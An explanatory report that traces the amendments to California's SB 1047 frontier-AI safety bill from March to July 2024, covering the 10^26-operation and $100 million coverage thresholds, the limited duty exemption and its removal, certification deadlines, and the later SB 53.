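# Amendments to California's SB 1047 between March and July 2024

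## The bill as introduced and its eight amended versions up to 3 July 2024

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models and allowed the state's Attorney General to sue developers who neglected them. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it on 7 February. According to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), the Senate passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1, the Assembly passed a later version on 28 August, and the Governor vetoed it on 29 September.

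LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve printed texts of SB 1047: the original, ten amended versions and the final one that went to the Governor. Eight of the amended versions date from between 20 March and 3 July, before the Assembly Appropriations Committee took the bill up. An accurate description of one version can therefore be wrong about the next, and some objections from the spring concern clauses that were gone by July.

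In California the author of a bill is the legislator who carries it, while its sponsors are outside organisations that propose it or campaign for it. The original text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), names Wiener as its only author. Senators Roth and Stern had joined as coauthors by 8 April and Senator Rubio by 5 June; all four were Democrats. The bill had three sponsors:

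- the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a research non-profit in San Francisco;
- Economic Security California Action, a group that campaigns on economic policy;
- Encode Justice, a youth-led organisation that campaigns for AI regulation.

Wiener told Politico that he wanted to act on the risks of powerful models, including cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, before it was too late. He believed lawmakers had failed to do that with social media.

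### Models, training and computing power

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine its output for a given input. Developers train a model by repeatedly running large amounts of data through it and adjusting the weights until the outputs are close enough to what they want. Training is arithmetic, so the number of operations roughly measures how much computing it took. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers with decimal places. SB 1047 also counted operations on whole numbers.

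From the first version the bill drew its line at 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Another of the bill's own definitions gives a sense of the scale. A "computing cluster", whose operator also had duties under the bill, was a network of machines with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at its maximum without a pause, would need 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds to reach the line, or about eleven and a half days. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so a real training run would take longer. A model above the line was a "covered model". (From 5 June the computing also had to cost more than $100 million.)

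Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, which changes some or all of its weights. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical notes, for example. Fine-tuning usually takes a small fraction of the computing used to train the original model. For most of the period, the bill used the term "derivative model" for a fine-tuned model, an exact copy, or a model combined with other software.

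Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and let customers send it questions, while others publish the weights, making it an open-weight model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it, fine-tune it or remove its safeguards, and the original developer cannot practically recall the copies. The bill used the term "open-source artificial intelligence model", which it defined as a model that people may freely obtain, modify and redistribute. "Open-weight" is more exact because developers often publish the weights without the data or code behind them.

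### What a developer would have had to do

The bill's outline was in place from the start. The law firm DLA Piper's *California's SB-1047* (2024) describes the introduced text as including a safety determination before training, safety requirements, incident reports, civil penalties and a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. The California Legislature's text of 8 April gives the details. As an example, suppose a company plans to train a new model with 3 × 10^26 operations.

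Before training a model, the company would have had to ask whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model had, or might come close to having, a "hazardous capability". A model had such a capability if people could use it to enable one of several catastrophes that would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model, such as a weapon causing mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The company had to allow a margin for safety and for later modifications to the model, and consider official guidance and industry practice.

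As a shortcut, a company could make the determination if it expected its model to do worse on all the relevant benchmarks (standard tests of performance) than a model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities, and to have no greater general capability. Either way, the company had to certify its reasons to the Frontier Model Division under penalty of perjury. It was then exempt from most of the remaining duties. A company that made the determination in good faith but turned out to be wrong stayed in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of the end of training and stopped operating the model until it met the other duties.

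A company that could not make the determination had nine duties to meet before training. Several were practical:

- protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers;
- be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly;
- write a safety and security protocol, put senior staff in charge of it, review it every year and give the Division a copy.

The protocol, which was central to the scheme, had to name specific tests and the results that would be sufficient to rule out a hazardous capability. It also had to describe how testers would account for fine-tuning by experts trying to bring out dangerous abilities, and the conditions under which the company would shut the model down. The last of the nine duties barred the company from starting training if an unreasonable risk remained that someone, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause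 a critical harm.

After training, the company had to test the model's capabilities, which gave it a second opportunity to make the determination. If the model still did not qualify, the company had more duties before release. It needed reasonable safeguards against users causing a critical harm with the model or a derivative of it. It had to make the model's actions traceable, as far as reasonably possible, to the model and the user responsible. It also had to set requirements for developers who built on the model, and to withhold the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

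After release, the company still had to re-examine its safeguards periodically and send the Division an annual certification signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. It also had 72 hours to report any safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights. The reporting requirement applied to every covered model, including those with a positive safety determination.

Besides regulating developers, the bill required operators of computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, keep records for seven years and be able to shut down in an emergency. It protected employees who reported violations to the Attorney General. It also called for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, but only if the Legislature later funded it.

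All eight amendments kept this sequence (before training, before release, afterwards). They changed who had to follow it, whether a developer could leave it early, and what each step required.

### How California legislators amend a bill

Each time either house adopts amendments, the Legislature reprints the whole bill. The latest printed text is called the "bill in print". While a bill is in committee, its text can be amended in two ways, and each is recorded in different standard wording in the official history.

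The entry "From committee with author's amendments" means that the author submitted changes before the hearing. The committee sends the bill to the floor, the house adopts the changes at second reading, and the bill returns to the same committee without a vote on its merits. "Do pass as amended" means that the committee voted after a hearing to approve the bill on condition of certain changes. The house adopts these at second reading, and the bill moves to its next stage. Four of the eight versions (20 March, 16 April, 30 April and 5 June) contain author's amendments, and the other four (8 April, 16 May, 20 June and 3 July) followed committee votes.

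We should be careful about reading motives into these labels, because an author may willingly agree to a change labelled a committee amendment. The clearest example is the removal of the words "in 2024" from the definition of covered model. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the staff analysis for the hearing of 2 April, explains in a footnote that the words had accidentally been left in during earlier drafting and that Wiener had agreed to take them out. The deletion appeared in print on 8 April as a committee amendment, although it corrected the author's own mistake.

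The footnote also shows why an analysis can describe a text that is not yet in print. Committee staff write the analysis before the hearing, when the bill's author and the committee have often already agreed on changes, but the new version is printed only after the vote. The discrepancy is larger for the June hearing. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists the 5 June version in its heading, followed by "as proposed to be amended", and differs from that version in several places. For example, its summary describes a bill without the exemption for models that developers judged not dangerous. The version in print at the hearing on 18 June still had that exemption, and the text without it appeared two days later.

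Not every hearing produced a new version of the bill. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) records that the Senate Governmental Organization Committee passed the bill without amendment on 23 April, by 11 votes to 0.

### The nine texts compared

The dates and stages below come from BillSponsor's history of the bill. The heading of the California Legislature's 3 July text lists the same eight amendment dates, and LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) gives the same figures for the Assembly committee votes.

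| Text | Stage that produced it | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Introduction in the Senate | Original text, with a threshold of 10^26 operations "in 2024" |
| 20 March | Author's amendments, before the Senate Judiciary Committee | Edits to the definition of covered model, with "in 2024" left in by mistake |
| 8 April | Senate Judiciary Committee, 9–0 on 2 April | Minor: "in 2024" removed from the main threshold; "AI model" redefined |
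| 16 April | Author's amendments, before the Senate Governmental Organization Committee | "Positive safety determination" renamed "limited duty exemption" and made optional |
| 30 April | Author's amendments, before the Senate Appropriations Committee | Minor edits; outline and main definitions unchanged |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee, 5–0 on 16 May | Minor edits; outline and main definitions unchanged |
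| 5 June | Author's amendments, before the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | $100 million cost condition; 25 percent rule for fine-tuning; "reasonable assurance" |
| 20 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 8–0 on 18 June | Limited duty exemption deleted; "covered model derivative" introduced |
| 3 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee, 9–1 on 2 July | Changes to enforcement |

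The official prints strike through deleted words and italicize new ones. Many reposted copies lose this formatting, so old and new wording run together. For example, one copy of the April bill contains the phrase "shall may determine" in a provision on whether a developer's model qualifies. Later prints have only "may" there, which confirms that it replaced "shall".

That copy has the number 96 at the foot of its pages. It is the version of 16 April, the latest amendment date in its heading. The numbering also fits, because the final text, the California Legislature's enrolled bill, has the number 88, and adding one for each earlier print gives 96 for 16 April.

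The edits of 8 April were minor. According to JD Supra, a legal commentary site, the main threshold in the introduced bill was more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", which one could read as covering only models trained that year. The edits removed this reading by deleting "in 2024" from the main threshold. The words stayed in an alternative test, which covered models that could perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That test needed a date for the comparison.

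The other April edit changed the definition of an AI model. The March version described a system "designed to operate" with some autonomy, while the new one described an "engineered or machine-based system" that "may operate" with some autonomy. The Judiciary Committee's staff had argued that the dozens of AI bills then before the Legislature should share a definition, and had quoted one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, that begins with the same phrase about engineered systems. The edit probably came from this wish for common wording, and we see no sign that it reflected a dispute over SB 1047 itself.

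The 16 April version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), was the first since March to make a substantive change. It also changed "Systems" to "Models" in the heading, which now matched the short title in the bill's first section, and renamed the positive safety determination the limited duty exemption. The test for obtaining the exemption stayed the same, but changing "shall" to "may" let a developer skip the question of whether a model qualified and accept the full set of duties.

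Other changes in the same text loosened some requirements and tightened others. The guidance that developers had to follow no longer included standards from standard-setting bodies or practices recognised by academic or non-profit experts. A model acting on its own now counted as a safety incident only if its behaviour materially raised the risk of someone using a hazardous capability. However, developers now had to make their annual certification under penalty of perjury. Safety protocols now also had to address the possibility that people might use a covered model to modify models or to create another covered model with hazardous capabilities. On balance, we would call the 16 April version a clarification with some loosening. It did not narrow the range of models that the bill covered.

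The next two versions changed little in the parts of the bill that people argued about, so the bill that the Senate approved on 21 May was in most respects the bill of mid-April. The California Legislature's text of 5 June shows old and new wording together, and removing the June additions leaves the text of 16 May. Its definitions of covered model, derivative model, full shutdown and limited duty exemption are those of 16 April, and the official summary at the head of the bill is nearly the same. The exact dates of two small additions are less clear. The word "grave" entered the catch-all clause about "other threats" to public safety between 16 April and 5 June. A tenth duty before training, to take other "reasonably necessary" measures, entered between 8 April and 5 June.

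The large changes began in the Assembly. On 5 June Wiener's amendments replaced the performance-based test in the definition of covered model with a requirement that computing costs exceed $100 million. A model fine-tuned with more than 25 percent of the computing used to train the original no longer counted as a derivative. To qualify for the exemption, developers now had to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model had no hazardous capability, rather than "reasonably exclude the possibility" of one. The April texts had already used "reasonable assurance" for the safety protocol, but the June amendments added a definition, under which it does not mean full or practical certainty. They also limited the shutdown duty to machines controlled by the original developer or a cluster operator.

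The 20 June version changed the structure of the bill. It removed the limited duty exemption, so a company would no longer begin by asking whether it could avoid the later steps. It replaced hazardous capability with critical harm as the bill's central concept. It also added a board to oversee the Frontier Model Division and required outside audits from 2028. According to the committee's analysis, Wiener promised to keep working on enforcement, whistleblower protections and the place of CalCompute.

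The 3 July version addressed enforcement. The Assembly amended the bill that day and sent it to the Appropriations Committee (California Senate, *Senate Daily Summary*, 2024). In a summary dated 19 July, the law firm Orrick (2024) still expected the bill to impose "substantial compliance obligations" on those who train the most powerful models, and warned that more amendments might follow, as they did on 19 August.

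## Which models were covered, and the $100 million training-cost condition

Nearly every duty in SB 1047 applied to "covered models", so that definition largely determined whom the bill would regulate. In the spring, a model could qualify by a computing test (its training used more than 10^26 operations) or a performance test (its training used enough computing to match the performance of a model trained with that many operations in 2024). The 5 June amendments replaced the performance test with the $100 million training-cost condition. Two weeks later, the Assembly amended the bill to let a state office change the number of operations starting in 2027, but not the dollar figure.

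### The line at 10^26 operations

The Senate Judiciary Committee's April staff analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), includes Wiener's explanation for choosing 10^26 operations as the threshold. He argued that the average performance of AI models rises predictably with the computing used to train them, although performance on any single task is harder to predict. He put the largest models of the day at about 10^25 operations. He said developers and independent auditors had tested such models and suggested that they did not yet have hazardous capabilities but showed warning signs that much larger ones might. He concluded that it was prudent to test models above 10^26 operations before release.

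This argument supports a threshold somewhere above the largest existing models, but it would support 5 × 10^25 about as well as 10^26. The 10^26 figure probably came from President Biden's executive order on AI, which used the same threshold for its reporting requirements.

According to the same analysis, a coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) wrote that any such threshold would be obsolete within a year, so the law would have to change again. The coalition also objected to treating size as a measure of risk. It argued that smaller or weaker models can be more dangerous than large ones, so the definition would miss small malicious models and burden large responsible ones.

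The bill partly answered the complaint that it was too broad, because developers that could rule out hazardous capabilities escaped most of the duties. The complaint that it was too narrow is harder to answer. A small model trained on data about dangerous pathogens, using 10^23 operations, would fall below the computing threshold by a factor of a thousand. It would almost certainly not qualify under the performance test either, because that test used benchmarks of general performance. None of the amendments up to July brought such models into the bill.

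### The performance test and the words "in 2024"

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, so a threshold based on a fixed number of operations gradually stops identifying the models a legislature meant to cover. The Senate committee's staff described the performance test as the bill's response to that problem.

The bill introduced in February defined covered models loosely. It included any model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, "or a model that could reasonably be expected to have similar performance" on common benchmarks. Industry best practices and standard-setting organisations would determine whether performance was similar. Another clause covered models that fell below the threshold on a specific benchmark but otherwise had similar general capability.

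The March amendments removed the clause on general capability and the reference to standard-setting organisations, and changed "similar performance" to "similar or greater performance". The 8 April print of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) preserves the March wording alongside its own corrections. The change to "similar or greater" closed a gap in the February text, which, read literally, did not cover a model trained in 2026 with 10^27 operations. Such a model would not have been trained in 2024, and its performance would be better than the reference model's rather than similar to it.

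From March until June, the performance test covered any model trained with enough computing that one could reasonably expect it to do at least as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Because the benchmark was fixed at 2024 performance, the computing needed to meet it would fall as training methods improved. For example, if methods in 2027 got twice as much out of each operation as those of 2024, a model trained that year with 5 × 10^25 operations should match a 2024 model trained with 10^26, so the bill would cover it. If methods became ten times as efficient, the effective threshold would drop to 10^25.

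Without "in 2024", the natural comparison is with a model trained on 10^26 operations using current methods. That model would also benefit from the company's improved methods, so a model trained on 5 × 10^25 operations would no longer match it. The performance required would rise as methods improved, and the test would add nothing to the computing test except models from developers whose methods were well ahead of everyone else's.

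The same two words also appeared in the computing test, and were the drafting slip that Wiener agreed to correct in April. They probably mattered little there, because even if they limited that test to models trained in 2024, the performance test would very likely have covered a model trained in 2025 with 2 × 10^26 operations.

The April correction applied only to paragraph (f)(1), the computing test. The phrase "in 2024" remained in (f)(2), the performance test, so it appears again among the deletions of 5 June, when the Assembly struck out that whole paragraph.

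### Objections to the performance test

The committee's staff thought the definition was unclear and asked who would decide which benchmarks were common. The February text had partly answered this by pointing to industry practice and standard-setting organisations, but the March amendments removed that language without replacing it. Wiener promised to keep working on ways for developers to tell whether the bill covered their models.

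The performance test also relied on a hypothetical reference point. By Wiener's own account, nobody had yet trained a model with 10^26 operations, so a developer would have had to estimate how well such a model would have scored and compare that with the expected score of its own planned model. The test would also have made it harder for operators of computing clusters to know which large customers they had to identify, because the amount of computing that triggered this duty would have fallen at a rate that nobody published.

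MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, written in the week of the June amendments, reports that smaller companies worried about the same trend and feared the bill would eventually cover smaller models. Critics also expected many models to pass 10^26 operations in the near future. MultiState describes another concern, about models that score worse on any given benchmark but have similar general capability. This part of the criticism was out of date, because it closely matches a February clause that the March amendments had already deleted.

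The main worry was sound, however. Suppose a model cost $100 million to train in 2024 and just met the threshold. If the price of computing halved and training methods became twice as efficient, a model with the same performance would cost $25 million. If both happened again, it would cost about $6 million, which many startups could afford, and the performance test would still have covered it. The effect on these companies would have depended on how easily they could claim the exemption for models without hazardous capabilities.

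### What changed on 5 June

On 20 May, the day before the Senate vote, Wiener asked critics for suggestions in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (Wiener, 2024). He noted that more than three months remained for feedback and amendments, and said his staff were planning a town hall. The new definition was in print 16 days later.

The 5 June version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covers a model only if it meets both of these conditions:

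- its training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations;
- that quantity of computing would cost more than $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing, as the developer reasonably assesses them at the time of training.

From 1 January 2026, the dollar figure was to rise each year with California's consumer price index, rounded to the nearest $100. The amended bill dropped the performance test, but by oversight the shortcut to the exemption still referred to the benchmarks "relevant under" the definition of covered model, which no longer mentioned any.

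The cost in this definition is the average market price of the computing used in training, even if the company owns its chips or has negotiated a large discount. Salaries and data purchases do not count. These rules make the figure harder to manipulate through accounting, but they also mean that a company cannot find it in its own books.

Wiener said "We're not looking to cover startups" and that he wanted the bill to be "light touch", according to *Wiener*, a Transformer news item from shortly before the amendments appeared. In the statement that MultiState quotes, he said that the bill now focused on well-resourced developers of the most powerful models and left startups free to innovate.

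The evidence that the startups' criticism caused the cost condition is strong, since Wiener, the bill's author, gave it as his reason. The evidence linking the April complaints about benchmarks to the deletion of the performance test is a little weaker. Wiener had promised the Senate committee more clarity, and deleting the test provided it, but it also served startups. MultiState presents both changes as a response to concerns about smaller developers.

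CalChamber objected to using size as a measure of risk, but after 5 June the definition depended only on size, measured by the operations and dollars used in training.

### When $100 million is more than 10^26 operations

At a price of one dollar per 10^18 operations, 10^26 operations cost $100 million. The cost condition makes a difference only if computing costs less than that, in which case some models trained with more than 10^26 operations fall outside the bill.

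Cloud companies charge by the hour, so the price has to be converted. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in a real training run. The run then needs

10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

or about 69.4 million chip-hours. The cost reaches $100 million when a chip-hour costs about $1.44. The table applies the same sum to other prices, all of them chosen for illustration.

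| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Line for coverage, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $208 million | 10^26 |
| $2.00 | $139 million | 10^26 |
| $1.44 | $100 million | 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.44 × 10^26 |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.88 × 10^26 |

The cost of a training run depends on chip speed as well as the hourly price, so a price list for 2026 would not settle where the line for coverage stood that year. A newer chip that manages 10^15 useful operations per second needs only 27.8 million hours for the same run of 10^26 operations. At $2 an hour, that run costs about $56 million and the line rises to 1.8 × 10^26 operations, even though $2 was comfortably above the break-even price for the slower chip.

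Indexing the threshold to inflation adds slightly to the effect of a fall in the price of computing. If consumer prices rise by 3 percent, the threshold becomes $103 million and the break-even price for the slower chip rises from $1.44 to about $1.48.

Estimates from 2024 fell on both sides of $100 million. Zvi Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* cites rough calculations by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who put the cost of 10^26 operations at $70 million, or $110 million on rented A100s, an older Nvidia chip. In the units used above, these are 70 cents and $1.10 per 10^18 operations. Clark also expected the forthcoming B100 chip to reduce the cost much further. The figures are second-hand, and Mowshowitz calls them napkin math. Still, they suggest that in the month the condition entered the bill, a developer could have argued either way about whether a model just above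 10^26 operations was covered, depending on which chips the developer thought representative of the market.

Supporters of the bill often treated the computing-power and cost conditions as nearly the same. Encode Justice, one of the sponsors, told the Assembly committee that models above 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million to develop. That may well have been true of total development costs, which include staff and experiments, but the bill counted only the cost of computing.

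### Criticism from both directions

Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI who supported the bill, called the new definition "The Big Flip". He objected to the change from "or" to "and". In the spring a model was covered if it passed the computing test *or* the performance test, and now it had to pass the computing test *and* meet the cost condition. The old definition broadened every year as methods improved, but he argued that the new one would narrow every year. He expected the narrowing to begin in 2024, when the price of 10^26 operations seemed likely to fall below $100 million.

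Cheaper computing lets a company use more operations while staying under $100 million, and better methods improve the performance it gets from each operation. Suppose that, starting from the break-even price, the price halves and efficiency doubles. A company can now train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations for $100 million, and that model performs like one that would have needed 4 × 10^26 operations under the old methods. The bill does not cover this model, whereas under the spring text the same doubling in efficiency would have lowered the effective threshold to 5 × 10^25 operations.

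Mowshowitz did not expect the practical loss to be large. The biggest developers would soon spend far more than $100 million on a training run, so a company that stayed below that figure would usually be behind a developer whose model the bill covered. Such a company would also have had a good claim to the exemption under the old text, so he thought the cost condition would mostly save it paperwork. He also saw a political benefit, since it was now plainly wrong to say that the bill would regulate academics or small businesses.

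This reassurance holds if a model is dangerous because it is ahead of everything else available, since a cheaper model two years behind the frontier would add little danger. It is weaker if the danger comes from reaching some absolute level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through producing a pathogen. The first model at that level may well be covered, but cheaper models that reach it later will not be, and they might also have weaker safeguards. According to MultiState, supporters of regulation made the simpler argument that covering only the largest and best-financed models diluted the bill and shortened its useful life.

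Opponents disliked the cost condition for other reasons. The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024), sent in June, objected that the cost of a training run is not always easy to state. The signatories feared that the Frontier Model Division would have an incentive to investigate companies' finances to check whether they had exceeded the threshold. They also thought it unfair that a company's obligations would depend on when it trained its model.

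For example, suppose a company trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations on the slower chips described above, when a chip-hour costs $1.30. The computing is worth $108 million, so the model is covered. Six months later a chip-hour costs $1.10, and a competitor trains an equivalent model for $92 million. The competitor has no duties under the bill, but the first company keeps its duties for as long as it offers the model.

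The objection's arithmetic is correct, and it concerns the same feature that troubled Mowshowitz. The coalition saw the condition as a reason to reject the bill, while Mowshowitz would have kept the performance test, which would have covered both companies' models.

The worry about intrusive investigations looks weaker because the bill valued computing at market prices. A regulator would mainly have needed to know how many operations a company had used and on what chips, and it would have needed the number of operations under any version of the definition.

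### The power to reset the threshold from 2027

An amendment on 20 June directly addressed CalChamber's prediction that the threshold would soon be obsolete. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the staff analysis for the hearing two days earlier, sets out the amendment and the reasons for it. The threshold would stay at 10^26 operations until the end of 2026. The Frontier Model Division would issue regulations updating it by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. If the Division missed the deadline, 10^26 would continue to apply until it issued the regulations.

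Before this, the Division was to publish guidance by July 2026 on how to tell whether a model was covered. Now it could change the threshold for coverage. An updated threshold had to reflect technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and to pick out the models that posed the greatest risk of enabling critical harms. The Division also had to consider how much computing had gone into models already identified as dangerous, similar thresholds in federal law, and the views of academics, industry, government and the open-source community.

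The staff gave reasons both to lower the threshold and to raise it. They thought it possible but unlikely that a model like GPT-4, then one of the most advanced, could cause a critical harm. Better training data and designs might one day make a model of 10^25 operations dangerous, and the European Union had already set a comparable threshold at that level. But models of 10^26 operations might turn out to be harmless. In five years, when far larger models existed, testing them rigorously might make no sense, and the Division could be overwhelmed.

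The Division could not change the $100 million figure. The staff acknowledged that the Legislature might have to change it if 10^26 operations came to cost less than that and models of this size proved broadly capable of causing critical harms. In their summary, they presented the fixed sum as a reassurance to smaller developers.

This limit was more severe than the staff's discussion suggests. Consider their own example of a dangerous model with 10^25 operations. At the break-even price, that much computing costs $10 million. The Division could have lowered its threshold to 10^25 and the model would still have been outside the bill, because it would have failed the cost condition. To reach $100 million with 10^25 operations on the slower chips, a chip-hour would have to cost about $14.40. Lowering the threshold could therefore bring in new models only while computing cost more than a dollar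 per 10^18 operations, and then only those that still cost over $100 million. Raising the threshold had no such obstacle. The power was in practice mostly a power to release models from the bill. (The Division could also reset a separate threshold for fine-tuned versions of covered models, which carried no dollar condition of its own.)

The June amendments also made a small fix to the cost condition. Developers would now assess prices "at the start of training" rather than "at the time of training", and Orrick still quotes the new wording in July. Large training runs can last for months, and the old phrase left it unclear which month's price to use. If a run of 10^26 operations begins when a chip-hour costs $1.50 and ends when it costs $1.30, the computing is worth $104 million at the first price and $90 million at the second. Under the new phrase the first price applies, so this run would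 be covered, and the developer would know that before training.

The later amendments kept the 2027 change in the definition of covered models. *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis of the version that passed the Assembly in August, describes a definition that changes on 1 January 2027.

### How SB 53 drew the line in 2025

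When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September, he highlighted concerns about which models it covered, according to Foley & Lardner's *California Dreamin'* (2024). In his veto message, he asked for an approach informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, a narrower bill that concentrated on transparency. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, gives the definitions as they stood that July, when the bill still had to pass the Assembly. The bill kept the figure of 10^26 operations but used it to identify companies. It defined a "large developer" as anyone who had trained, or begun to train, at least one foundation model with more than that amount of computing. A foundation model was one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable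 to many tasks. The July text had no performance test and no condition about training cost.

To protect smaller startups, the committee proposed that a large developer must also have annual revenue above $100 million. SB 1047 applied the same figure to training cost, and the two tests can give opposite results. An established company with billions in revenue that trains a model of 1.2 × 10^26 operations for $80 million would have been exempt from SB 1047 but covered by SB 53. A new laboratory that spends $500 million from investors on a training run and has no sales yet would have been covered by SB 1047 but exempt under the proposed test. Cheaper computing would not shrink the coverage of a revenue test in the way that worried Mowshowitz, but the test would miss wealthy newcomers.

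SB 53 also allowed its definition to be updated from 2027, this time by the Attorney General. Some of the accompanying instructions seem to respond to the complaints of 2024. The Attorney General had to consider whether a company could tell before training that the rules would apply to it, how simple the determination was, and whether outsiders could verify it. If developers with fewer resources, or those well behind the frontier, created substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General had to report this to the Legislature with a proposal, but could not extend the definition to them without new legislation.

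According to the committee staff's summary, the July definition had no rule for adding the computing used in later fine-tuning to the original total. Instead, a large developer had to explain in its safety protocol how it decided whether a change to a model was substantial enough to require new assessments and a new transparency report.

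## The exemption for models judged not dangerous, and its removal

Until 20 June 2024, a developer could avoid most of SB 1047's duties for a covered model by determining that the model had no hazardous capability. The bill called this a "positive safety determination" until 16 April and a "limited duty exemption" afterwards. The bill relied heavily on this exemption to limit its duties to dangerous models, because the definition of a covered model could select models only by size, capability or cost. The Assembly deleted the exemption in June, partly because of an argument that Senate staff had rejected in April.

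Models outside the bill's definition of a covered model never needed the exemption. Mowshowitz's *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, a guide to the spring text, starts with a developer whose planned model would use fewer than 10^26 operations and is expected to be less capable than the best models of 2024. That developer did not have to file or decide anything.

### The finding before training

Under the California Legislature's text of 16 April, one of two ways a developer could reach the finding before training was to argue from scratch that it could reasonably exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability. The argument had to allow for "posttraining modifications", a broad term that covered further training, new tools or data, the removal of safeguards, and combination with other software. A capability counted even if it would appear only after outside experts had modified the model to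 bring it out. For example, a company planning a model that would refuse questions about pathogens had to consider what the model could do without the refusals, because someone could train them away.

The other way to qualify for the exemption was the shortcut of comparing the model with a stronger one on all the relevant benchmarks and on general capability. The stronger model had to be either a noncovered model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities" or a covered model that already had an exemption. Being slightly weaker than the best existing model was therefore not enough if that model had failed its tests and was operating under the full set of duties.

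An exempt model would usually have been a more useful comparison than a noncovered one. In April a noncovered model had to fall below both the computing and performance thresholds, so a developer using more than 10^26 operations would normally expect its own model to perform better, unless that model had a narrow purpose or was trained very inefficiently. But once one company had tested a strong model and claimed an exemption for it, every company with a weaker model could have cited the result. Only developers at the frontier would have had to make the case for an exemption without such a comparison.

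The word "all" made this shortcut stricter than it looks. A model that scored lower on nineteen benchmarks and half a point higher on the twentieth did not qualify, even if the half point was noise. A faithful repetition of an exempt model didn't qualify either, because its scores would be equal rather than lower. But the shortcut was also loose, because it measured only general ability. A company could train a model heavily on virology papers, expect it to do worse than an exempt model on every common benchmark, and meet both conditions, even though the model might be more useful to someone making a biological weapon.

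By either route, the developer certified its reasons to the Frontier Model Division but did not have to wait for approval.

An exempt developer still had to publish its prices if it sold access to the model, follow the rules protecting whistleblowers, and periodically re-examine any safeguards it had adopted. It also had to report safety incidents, but the theft of weights and the failure of technical controls counted as incidents only for models without an exemption. An exempt developer therefore had to report only two kinds of incident: behaviour by the model itself that materially raised the risk of someone using a hazardous capability, and unauthorised use of such a capability. A model with no hazardous capability could hardly produce either, so the reporting duty served mainly to reveal models that had been wrongly judged not to have one.

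### Testing after training, and mistakes

A developer that could not make the finding before training could try again afterward, when the question was much easier to answer because the developer had a model to test.

The developer had more time to certify at this stage than before training. It had to certify its methods and results within 90 days of the finding, and no later than 30 days after putting the model into public or commercial use. If it made the finding on 1 March and released the model on 10 March, the certificate was due on 9 April. If it held the model back, it had until 30 May. A model could therefore be in public use for a month before the state saw the reasons for its exemption. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), the staff analysis for the April hearing, suggested that Wiener might make the two certification procedures consistent, but the bill still had both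 the 90-day and 30-day deadlines in June.

Developers that claimed the exemption before training a model had no duty to test it afterwards, but the 30-day rule for good-faith errors gave them a reason to do so promptly.

The 30 days ran from the end of training, regardless of when the developer noticed the mistake. If training ended on 1 March, a company that discovered on 20 March that its model could help plan an attack on a power grid had until 31 March to report it. A company that discovered this on 20 April had missed the deadline. It presumably also lost the exemption, since it could no longer rule out the capability it had just found. Whether it had broken the law in the meantime depended on whether its original finding had been unreasonable.

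A finding was unreasonable if the developer had ignored reasonably foreseeable risks, or weaknesses in its testing, and had reached the wrong answer as a result. Relying on such a finding did not release it from any duty. A risk counted as reasonably foreseeable if, by the time the developer released the model, either of these had already identified it:

- another developer of a comparable model;
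- the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Frontier Model Division, or an independent standards or testing organisation that either of them had cited.

An error reported in time under the 30-day rule did not count as an unreasonable finding.

The cut-off date was the model's release, which could come many months after the finding. Suppose a company claimed the exemption in January, and in May a competitor found that a similar model could run cyberattacks when given the right tools. If the company released its model in June without considering this, and the model had the same ability, its January finding was unreasonable. A careful developer would therefore have had to check again before release.

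The bill did not require the competitor to have published its discovery, so the rule, read literally, could hold a company responsible for overlooking a risk recorded only in a competitor's internal files. A court might well have rejected that reading of "reasonably foreseeable," but the bill did not rule it out.

### The catch-22 argument and the Senate staff's reply

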